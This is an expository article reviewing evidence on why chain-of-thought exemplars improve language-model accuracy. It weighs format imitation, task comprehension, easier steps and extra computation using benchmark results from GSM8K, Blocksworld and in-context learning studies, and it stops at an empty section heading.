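# Why Chain-of-Thought Exemplars Help Language Models: Format Imitation, Task Comprehension, Easier Steps or Extra Computation

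## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what needs explaining

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers a question. In its original form, the user puts a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its working shown, and then asks a new question. The model tends to show its working too, and on problems that take several steps it reaches the right answer far more often than without the worked examples. Researchers agree that this happened with the large models of 2022, but disagree about whether the examples contribute a format to copy, a hint about what the task is, a way to break the problem into easier steps, or just more computation before the answer.

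An exemplar is a solved example in the prompt, and a rationale is the reasoning written between its question and its answer. Generated steps are the reasoning that the model then writes for the new question. Rationales and generated steps have separate names because an experimenter can tamper with either one and leave the other alone.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. To produce text, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run, called a forward pass, sends the text through the network's fixed number of layers and produces one new token. A one-token answer therefore gets a single pass, however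 hard the question is. If the model writes fifty tokens of working first, it gets fifty more passes, and the later passes can use the tokens produced in earlier ones.

A trained model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, the model will usually continue in French. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the network's weights. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* that this is odd, because a string of unrelated solved examples looks quite unlike the ordinary text on which the model trained.

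The experiments use models at different stages of training. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, using sample responses and often human preferences. A reasoning-trained model has learned to write out its working at length before it answers, often through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, as checked by a program. The original chain-of-thought experiments predate reasoning-trained models.

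### One problem under two prompts

The standard illustration comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It uses two arithmetic stories like those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. In the exemplar, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

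Under standard prompting, the exemplar gives Roger's problem and only the final answer, 11. The model likewise answers the cafeteria question with only a number, 27, which is wrong. Under chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar includes a rationale before the answer: Roger had 5 balls, two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then works through 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gives the correct answer, 9. The model and the cafeteria question are the same in both cases, and the prompts differ only in the rationale.

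### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them on four arithmetic benchmarks. A fifth benchmark, which is multiple-choice, got four exemplars of its own. Their largest model was Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a network's size. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the previous best of 55%. That earlier result used a version of GPT-3 specially trained on such problems and a second model to check its answers.

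Some of their other results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Benchmark | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| PaLM 62B | GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM 8B | GSM8K | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3 175B | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | GSM8K | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| PaLM 540B | MultiArith (several steps) | 42.2 | 94.7 |
| PaLM 540B | SingleOp (one step) | 94.1 | 94.1 |
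| LaMDA 137B | MultiArith (several steps) | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| LaMDA 137B | SingleOp (one step) | 73.2 | 76.2 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting yields gains only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more, and observed that smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. In their own results, however, PaLM 62B tripled its score on GSM8K. Large size was also not enough to ensure a substantial gain, since *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found little improvement over standard prompting in the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning.

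The threshold seems to be specific to the models of the time. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters that went from 3 to 11 correct out of 12 arithmetic word problems when the prompt included three worked examples. This is only weak evidence, because the score over all 40 test items rose only from 14 to 17, less than the improvement the developers had set in advance as their target.

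The gain also depended on the number of steps in the problem. PaLM 540B gained nothing on one-step problems, but it was already solving 94% of them. LaMDA, an older Google model, is more informative because it had 27 points of room to improve on one-step problems. It gained 3 points on those and 37 on multi-step problems. Whatever the rationales provide seems to help little when a problem has only one step.

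The wording of the rationales mattered less, at least in arithmetic. Three of the researchers wrote rationales independently, and one of them wrote a second, terser set. LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% to 17.6% across the four sets, compared with 6.5% under standard prompting. On other tasks, accuracy could depend heavily on who wrote the rationales. In a task that involved tracking whether a coin was still heads up, accuracy was 99.6% with one person's rationales and 71.4% with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers failed to write any prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

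The models could also write longer chains of reasoning than the exemplars showed, so they were not only filling in a template of fixed length. Given exemplars that joined the last letters of two-word names, PaLM 540B scored 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names, where standard prompting failed. Wei and colleagues also tried exemplars that replaced the reasoning with a bare equation or a row of dots, or placed it after the answer. On GSM8K, none of these helped as much as a full rationale.

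### The same effect without exemplars

A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues dropped the exemplars in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, then fed its text back with a phrase asking for the final answer. This method, called zero-shot chain of thought, raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, on GSM8K from 10.4% without the added sentence to 40.7% with it. On MultiArith, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

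In the same paper, eight exemplars without rationales brought the model to 15.6% on GSM8K. Two exemplars with rationales brought it to 41.3%, about level with the bare instruction, and eight brought it to 48.7%. So one general-purpose sentence produced roughly four fifths of the gain from 10.4% to 48.7%. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing out steps at all, and exemplars are one way to get the model to do that. A smaller benefit of exemplars is that each ended with its answer in a set form, which the model then followed. The instruction didn't provide such a form, so Kojima and colleagues needed a second prompt.

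In practice, explicit requests for reasoning replaced exemplars, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes when it reprints the apples example. By 2026 even the request is often unnecessary. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models and found that they keep writing steps when told not to. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode switched off, still showed explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. When strictly told to give only the answer to such questions, five of the models complied about 40% of the time, and their accuracy fell by about 15 points on average. The 2022 comparison between a model that answers at once and one that writes steps first is now hard to set up, but suppressing the steps still lowers accuracy.

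### Two links to explain

An explanation of the 2022 results has to cover two links, one from the exemplars to the generated steps and one from the generated steps to the answer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT*, write the split as a product of probabilities. With *p* for the whole prompt (exemplars, instructions and question), *s* for the generated steps and *a* for the answer, it reads:

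P(*s*, *a* | *p*) = P(*s* | *p*) × P(*a* | *p*, *s*)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes these steps given this prompt. The second is the probability that it gives this answer once it has written the steps. The equation holds for any model that writes steps before answers, so it does not support one theory over another. But it splits the question of why exemplars help into two, one for each factor, and an experiment on one factor may not test the other.

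There is direct evidence for the first link, that exemplars shape the steps. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compared steps written after exemplars with steps written after a bare instruction. The steps written after exemplars had more of the words that give reasoning its structure and fewer verbs. Even exemplars from an unrelated task had this effect, and the model still reasoned about the question it was asked.

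The second link is strong in some cases and nearly absent in others. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-3.5 write steps for GSM8K problems, edited the steps, and then had the model finish with an answer. It scored 74.2% with its own steps, 100% with correct steps in their place, and 1.8% with the digits in its steps randomly changed, so its answers followed the steps almost completely. On sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, it scored 78.2%, 76.8% and 76.4% under the same three conditions, so it was not getting those answers from the written steps.

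Results also differ between models and, apparently, between tests. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which extends that work, found that corrupting the steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K only from 94.6% to 93.2%, although the earlier paper had listed GPT-4 on GSM8K among the cases where the steps do determine the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for individual steps that raise the model's chance of success. It found at least one in 58% of ordinary responses, but in only 15% of responses when the prompt contained a cue to the answer.

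The split is incomplete because *p* also appears in the second factor. Exemplars can change how much the model relies on its steps, as well as the steps themselves. Bao and colleagues measured this reliance across six tasks by editing the steps. The edits shifted GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points with no exemplars in the prompt, 25.1 with two, and 22.9 with eight. The effect of exemplars here is modest, but it means that some of what they do may not depend on the wording of the steps.

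On the format view, exemplars help mainly by showing the form an answer should take. On the task-comprehension view, they help mainly by conveying what the task is, rather than how to solve it. Both views mainly concern the first link, which is what the model takes from the prompt, and leave open why writing steps should improve the answer.

The easier-steps view, which concerns that second matter, is that the steps split one hard prediction into several easier ones. The model works out 23 − 20 and then 3 + 6, instead of predicting 9 directly from the cafeteria story. The extra-computation view is that a longer output gives the model more forward passes before it answers, whatever the tokens are.

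So some of these views can be true together. Exemplars might show a form, and writing in that form might make each prediction easier. Jiao and colleagues offer a mathematical theory that combines views in this way, in which exemplars reduce ambiguity about the task and rationales lead the model to break the problem into sub-tasks it mastered in pretraining. The views compete mainly when they explain the same link. If replacing the generated steps with dots worked just as well, that would count strongly against the easier-steps view. If the dots didn't help at all, that would count strongly against the extra-computation view, at least for that model and task. The views of the first link conflict less sharply because they are about what exemplars mainly convey. Exemplars could convey both a form and a task, in which case the question is how much of the benefit each accounts for.

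### Measuring what an altered prompt keeps

The usual tool for that is the counterfactual prompt, in which the experimenter changes one feature of the exemplars and keeps the rest. If accuracy holds up, the feature was not doing much. "Holds up" needs a measure, and the natural one is the share of the gain kept:

share of the gain kept = (accuracy with altered exemplars − baseline) ÷ (accuracy with intact exemplars − baseline)

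The baseline is normally standard prompting. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues report 15.4% accuracy with standard prompting, 48.5% with intact exemplars and 39.5% with altered ones. The altered prompt keeps 81% of the intact prompt's accuracy (39.5 ÷ 48.5). But the rationales account for only the 33.1 points above the baseline, and the altered prompt keeps 24.1 of those points, or 73% of the gain.

The two measures can differ by much more than eight percentage points. With the same figures, an altered prompt that did no better than standard prompting would keep 32% of the accuracy and none of the gain. On ASDiv, an easier set of word problems, PaLM 540B scored 72.1% under standard prompting and 73.9% with rationales, so deleting every rationale would keep 98% of the accuracy and none of the gain.

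The share is unreliable when the gain is small, because the gain is its denominator. On ASDiv the gain is 1.8 points, so a one-point change in accuracy moves the share by more than 50 percentage points, and the result is mostly noise. The GSM8K share is also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues used 800 questions, and at that size an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, enough to move the 73% by about five points in either direction.

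## The view that exemplars mainly show the form of an answer

On the format view, a model mostly picks up the shape of a response from an exemplar, which is a few steps joined by words like "then" and "so", ending with "the answer is". The view has a weak and a strong version, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the other.

The weak version of this view is that exemplars prompt the model to use a step-by-step style it already learned in training. The model may reason well in that style, but it did not learn how from the exemplars. The strong version is that the model only imitates reasoning, and its answers are right when the problem resembles ones in its training data. Evidence that format matters can support the weak version by itself, but the strong version also requires evidence that the steps stop working on unfamiliar problems.

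### Exemplars with random labels

One of the main results behind the view comes from an experiment without rationales. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 exemplars of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points for most models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the models were learning the task from the pairing of texts and labels.

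Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the exemplars to see which mattered. Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from a text, but made almost no difference when the model worked in the other direction and scored how well the text fitted each label. When the exemplars listed only texts or only labels, the model did about as well as with no exemplars, or worse.

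In the most striking case, exemplars that paired random sentences with random labels kept 95% of the gain. That case used MetaICL, a small model with extra training in learning from exemplars. Min and colleagues found that this training made models depend more on format. In the comparable cases they list, the share was 75% to 87%.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about chain-of-thought prompting. A sentiment label is one word from a short list, and a large model can probably judge sentiment already, whereas a rationale contains a worked method that the model might use. The average loss was small, but GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases, and Min and colleagues note that other researchers found substantial losses when they reversed the labels instead of randomising them. The experiment also does not separate form from task, because the set of possible labels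 and the kind of text to expect are information about both the task and how an answer should look.

### Exemplars from another subject

Kojima and colleagues ran a more direct test, with rationales. They took exemplars from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and used them on two sets of mathematical problems. AQUA-RAT is also multiple-choice, so the answer format matched. MultiArith asks for a number, so it didn't. The results for text-davinci-002, in per cent correct, were:

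| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars or instruction | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| CommonsenseQA exemplars | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Exemplars from the right subject | 39.0 | 88.2 |

Kojima and colleagues took this as support for the idea that models use exemplars mostly to infer a repeated format, not the task itself. Compared with using no exemplars, the commonsense exemplars raised the score by almost the same amount on both benchmarks, 9.5 points on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. Exemplars from the right subject add 17 points on AQUA-RAT and 71 on MultiArith, which is the only reason the commonsense exemplars kept 57% of the available gain on the first and 13% on the second. This is weak evidence that matching formats made the difference, since it comes from one model, one run and two benchmarks that differ in more than their answer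 format.

The MultiArith column is also hard to explain under the weak version. The commonsense exemplars contained written reasoning, so they should have elicited the step-by-step style, yet the model scored 27.0% with them and 78.7% with a bare instruction. Perhaps the model picked up a style suited to choosing between options, or answered with a letter. Kojima and colleagues don't break the errors down, so it is hard to know.

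Their comparison of instructions is better evidence for the weak version. They tried 16 openings for the model's answer on MultiArith. Starting it with the word "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, nearly as good as "Let's think step by step". "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, both close to the 17.7% with no added phrase. The word "First," contains no method for solving arithmetic problems, so the model must have had one already.

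### Templates and accuracy

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, tried to measure models' imitation of exemplars. They ran six open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets with four exemplars in each prompt. Words for order and operations, such as "before" and "add", tended to come from the exemplars, and numbers from the question. The models seem to take the structure of an answer from the exemplars and fill it in with details from the problem.

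They then defined a template for a piece of reasoning: some starting quantities, an operation on them, a derived quantity, and a closing statement of the answer. "3 + 2 = 5. So the answer is 5" fits it. They counted how often a model's output on GSM8K fitted the template, using exemplars written for GSM8K and exemplars taken from the other datasets. Prompts that produced more template-like output also produced higher accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across five models and was statistically significant in four of them.

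Yang and colleagues propose that chain of thought prunes the space of outputs, leaving fewer plausible continuations at each token. They measured this with entropy, H = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th possible token. Entropy is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. It was lower with chain-of-thought prompts than with standard ones, and lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones. In the networks' later layers, chain of thought reduced the number of active neurons on open-ended tasks such as GSM8K but increased it on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that on fixed-answer tasks it amplifies the options instead of pruning them, which makes their explanation flexible enough to fit either result.

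The main objection is that a correlation between template and accuracy does not show that the template raises accuracy. Exemplars about sport differ from GSM8K in subject as well as structure, and either difference could lower the score. Fitting the template also involves more than form, because a model has to pick out quantities, operate on them and write down a result, which is most of what solving a word problem involves. A model that solved more problems for any reason would probably fit the template more often. The entropy result has the same weakness, since once a model has written "3 + 6 = 9" there is little doubt about what number comes next. Yang and colleagues accept that their evidence is suggestive, not causal. A causal test would change the template while keeping the worked content the same.

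Some causal evidence supports the idea behind the weak version, that the reasoning behaviours are already in the model, though it concerns reasoning training rather than exemplars. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with reasoning-trained versions of the same models. For each kind of reasoning behaviour, such as checking a result or backtracking, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that would induce it. As the base model wrote, they used the trained model to decide which direction to add and when. Steering only about 5–12% of tokens recovered roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between base models and versions trained by reinforcement learning.

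The same method recovered only 11% for models trained by copying a stronger model's reasoning, so those models seem to have learned something new. The 76% may also slightly overstate the base models' ability, because the trained model runs alongside and signals every point where it would have written something else. Still, the result makes it plausible that a prompt could trigger reasoning that a base model rarely shows unprompted.

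### The argument that it is only imitation

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, defend the strong version. Their full title adds that chain of thought is "just a tight constraint to imitate". They write mainly about the instruction to think step by step, but they apply the argument to exemplars too. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict the next token of human text, which is close to learning by copying an expert's demonstrations.
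2. A request for steps constrains what the model writes. It calls up patterns of explanation from the training data, forces the model to write intermediate text, and so steers it onto paths that resemble correct solutions.
3. The model follows these paths because of surface correlations, without grasping why one step leads to the next.
4. True reasoning requires new combinations of known rules, manipulation of abstract symbols, causal understanding, logical consistency, and generalisation to problems with a different structure.
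5. Copying surface patterns provides none of these, so chain of thought is not true reasoning.

The premise about training is right for base models, but we can infer little from it about what they learn. Calculating may be the most efficient way to predict the results of millions of different sums. The premise also describes reasoning-trained models poorly, since much of their training rewards correct answers rather than resemblance to a human demonstration.

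The premise about constraint is plausible, and Kojima and colleagues' result with "First," supports it. But the premise is also compatible with every other view. The easier-steps view, for example, starts from the same fact that each written step affects everything the model writes afterwards.

The argument therefore rests almost entirely on the premise about surface correlations, which Shao and Cheng assert without running any experiments. They do draw a testable prediction from it. A model that can add three-digit numbers by imitating the carrying procedure would fail at arithmetic in a radically unfamiliar system of symbols, they predict, because it could not derive that system's rules from first principles. But a person would also fail unless somebody explained the rules, so a fairer test would state the rules and use unfamiliar symbols.

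The best experimental support for the strong version comes from models that researchers trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used two operations on short strings of letters. One shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string.

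The models got everything right on combinations from their training. When the training covered three of the four possible combinations and the test used the fourth, the steps and the answer were both right in only 0.01% of cases. The steps were correct every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong, as one would expect if the strong version of the view were true.

The result may not carry over to large models. A model trained on only two operations has had little opportunity to learn how to combine operations in general. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models adapted quickly once the missing combination made up about 0.015% of the data in further training. A large model's training data contains a wide variety of procedures, so it is hard to say which new problems are unfamiliar to it in the same sense.

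### Problems that outgrow their exemplars

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested large language models on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the model rearranges a set of blocks into given stacks by moving one block at a time. New problems are easy to generate at any size, and a program can check whether a plan works.

They compared five chain-of-thought prompts, from the most general to the most specific:

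- The instruction "Let's think step by step", which could apply to any problem.
- A "progression proof", whose exemplars state the position of the blocks before and after every action and explain why the action is legal. It could apply to any formal planning problem.
- A "universal algorithm" for Blocksworld: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up.
- A stacking prompt for the special case in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack.
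- A version of the stacking prompt for stacks in alphabetical order.

For a fair comparison, they ran most of these prompts on the same 261 problems, all of which start with every block on the table and ask for one stack. Stechly and colleagues report these results, in per cent correct:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
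| Blocksworld exemplars without rationales | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Progression proof | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking exemplars without rationales | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific prompt came close to the full improvement, and that the models were matching patterns instead of learning a procedure. The table only partly supports this. The universal algorithm gave GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo most of the benefit of the stacking prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did considerably better with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. The prompt that failed was the progression proof, which is as step-by-step as the others but shows only how to check that an action is legal, not how to choose one. These results suggest that the form of the rationales was not enough,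 and that the models improved when the rationales contained a method they could apply.

The evidence on problem size is stronger. The exemplars showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems went up to 20. The method is the same for any stack size. Each block above the bottom one needs two actions, so a stack of three takes 4 actions and a stack of 20 takes 38. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew beyond those in the exemplars. If the models had learned the general procedure, size should have mattered much less.

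GPT-4-Turbo showed a similar decline when it joined the last letters of up to 20 words. An early sign of this appeared in the 2022 experiments, where PaLM 540B did much worse on four-word names than on three-word ones. As GPT-4-Turbo's lists grew longer, chain of thought eventually became no more accurate than direct answering. The model's answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues see this as a sign that exemplars change little beyond the style of the output. Coin flips were an exception, with accuracy above 90% up to about 30 flips.

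They also tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that small errors accumulate over many steps. In a test with single-digit arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo answered all 118 possible one-step problems correctly but failed on long expressions. This doesn't quite rule out accumulated errors, because in a long expression the model also has to find the next operation and copy everything else correctly. If it made such a mistake on 3% of steps, it would get only about 41% of 29-step problems right, even with perfect arithmetic.

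### Whether later models changed the planning result

Results improved greatly with later models. The same research group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning-trained model, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). Without exemplars, it solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary model solved 62.6%. But accuracy still fell as problems grew, and o1-preview solved only 23.6% of those with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps.

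By 2026 the limit had moved much further. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best specialised planning program solved 234. Both exemplars in the prompt came from other domains, so the models could not have copied the method for Blocksworld from them.

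Corrêa and colleagues also ran something close to a fair test of Shao and Cheng's prediction. They replaced every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string and left the rules intact. GPT-4.1 then solved none of the tasks, as the strong version predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. In four of the eight domains, Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised the original puzzle, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, where it never recognised the puzzle, its total fell only from 141 to 134.

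In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro a single exemplar, partly to show the format of the plan. The model found the shortest possible plans for some problems in which more than 100 blocks had to end up in particular places. When they rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, the model still found shortest possible plans, but it began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150.

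So the fading that Stechly and colleagues found applied to the models of early 2024, and the strong version does not describe these later models well. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from training on problems that require reasoning, and the later results don't show that models now learn more from exemplars. A model that plans well after seeing exemplars from other domains is getting its method from somewhere other than the exemplars, which is roughly the weak version's claim.

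Imitation can still lead to wrong answers. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning-trained models that copied intermediate steps, and sometimes even the conclusion, from an exemplar that shared much of its wording with the question. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that models matched the style of planning exemplars but got the plan wrong. These models did copy the look of a solution, but their errors don't explain how exemplars help models reach right answers.

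### What form cannot supply

The main difficulty for the strong version of this view is explaining why models reach the right answers. In the cafeteria problem, the incorrect steps 20 − 6 = 14 and 14 + 23 = 37 have the same form as the correct ones and use the same numbers. The model has to select the right quantities and operations, and an exemplar about tennis balls does not contain that information. The smaller models of 2022, for example, wrote fluent but illogical steps and got no benefit from them.

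A defender of the strong version can reply that the selection is itself pattern matching, on patterns from the training data. That may be true, but the patterns would have to be general enough to solve new problems with hundreds of blocks and meaningless names. The disagreement is then mostly about what counts as "reasoning", and more accuracy figures are unlikely to settle it.

The weak version avoids this difficulty because it leaves the selecting to abilities the model already has. However, it explains only how the exemplars lead to the steps.

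### What the view predicts

If exemplars mainly show the form of an answer, changing only the content of the rationales should lower accuracy slightly, and much less than changing only their form. Experiments with deliberately invalid rationales test the effect of changing the content. Exemplars from another subject should work nearly as well as exemplars from the right one if they share its form, and a short cue should often work as well as either. Models that write out steps without prompting should gain little from exemplars beyond a fixed format for the answer. Exemplars should also help little on a task whose individual steps the model cannot already carry out, however clearly the rationales explain them.

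If the strong version is right, accuracy should also collapse on sufficiently unfamiliar problems, even though the steps still look right. A convincing test on current models would need problems known to be unlike anything in their training data, which is hard to establish when that data is secret.

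## The view that exemplars tell the model what the task is

On the task-comprehension view, exemplars help mainly by showing the model which task to do. A list of digits without instructions, for instance, could be something to sort, continue or add up, and a few solved examples rule out most of these possibilities. The model then does the task with abilities it already has.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, applied this idea to rationales. They argued that the written steps in an exemplar may do little to teach a model how to solve a problem, and mostly act as a "beacon" for which symbols to copy into the output. Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh (2023), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?*, later made the broader claim that the steps "efficiently convey task understanding (what)" to the model. Knowing what to write is different from knowing what the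 question asks, and the experiments, at least in arithmetic, give more support to the claim that exemplars show the model what to write.

### In-context learning as inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed a theory that fits this view in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that a document's sentences are related. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document it is reading, a hidden property that Xie and colleagues call a concept. Examples in a prompt can trigger the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

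For a finite list of possible concepts, their formula is:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum is over the concepts. In each term, the first factor is the probability of the output if that concept were the right one, and the second is the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor, P(concept | prompt), is proportional to P(prompt | concept) × P(concept).

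Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two tasks are possible, giving a person's nationality or their occupation. Before any examples, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the nationality task and 0.8 to the occupation task. Each example, such as "Albert Einstein was German", has a probability of 0.6 under the nationality task and 0.1 under the occupation task, where "German" might be the start of "German physicist". "Polish", as the next completion, has the same two probabilities. After two examples, the weights are 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.072 for nationality and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for occupation, so the probability of the nationality task is 0.072 ÷ 0.080 = 0.9. The probability of "Polish" is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

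| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

Adding more examples to the prompt never raises the probability of "Polish" above 0.6, which is its probability when the task is certain. The examples only shift weight between tasks, and any information the model has about Marie Curie came from its training.

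Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become as good as possible as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that each example must give more information about the task than the prompt's odd format takes away. The format is odd because ordinary biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also proved that longer examples reduce the error even when some possible tasks are too similar to tell apart.

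Their proof covers only one-token answers, but it suggests how rationales could help on this view. A rationale adds many tokens to an exemplar, and each token adds a little evidence about the task. If ten tokens are each 1.2 times as likely under the right task as under a rival, their combined likelihood ratio is about 6, which is as much evidence as a whole example provides in the table above.

The proof also assumes that the training text came from a simple statistical process, that the model fits that text perfectly, and that the task in the prompt was one of the concepts behind it. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text of this kind, and the networks learned in context. But larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better, which the theory does not explain. And because the theory assumes that every task is already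 familiar, it can't be used to determine whether models also learn new methods from exemplars.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure the two possibilities separately. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples themselves. If a model only recognises tasks, its prediction *y* for a new input *x* does not depend on which label went with which example:

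P(*y* | *x*, {(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)}) = P(*y* | *x*, {*xᵢ*}, {*yᵢ*})

In other words, shuffling the labels among the examples would make no difference.

They compared three kinds of label on 16 classification datasets. Correct labels let a model both recognize the task and learn it from the exemplars, while random labels, as in Min and colleagues' experiment, only let it recognize the task. To isolate learning, they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, drew a new assignment for every test question, and removed every hint about the task from the prompt's wording.

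With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models got larger and were given more examples. Even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved steadily with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. So the large models of the time could do more than recognise a task, at least in this limited sense.

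There is some evidence that task recognition and task learning are distinct abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. But a model that works out that "1" stands for a positive review has only learned a new name for a distinction it already knew, and Pan and colleagues accept that their task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. Learning a method from a rationale would be a much bigger step, and Pan and colleagues' experiments contained no rationales.

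### Taking a rationale apart

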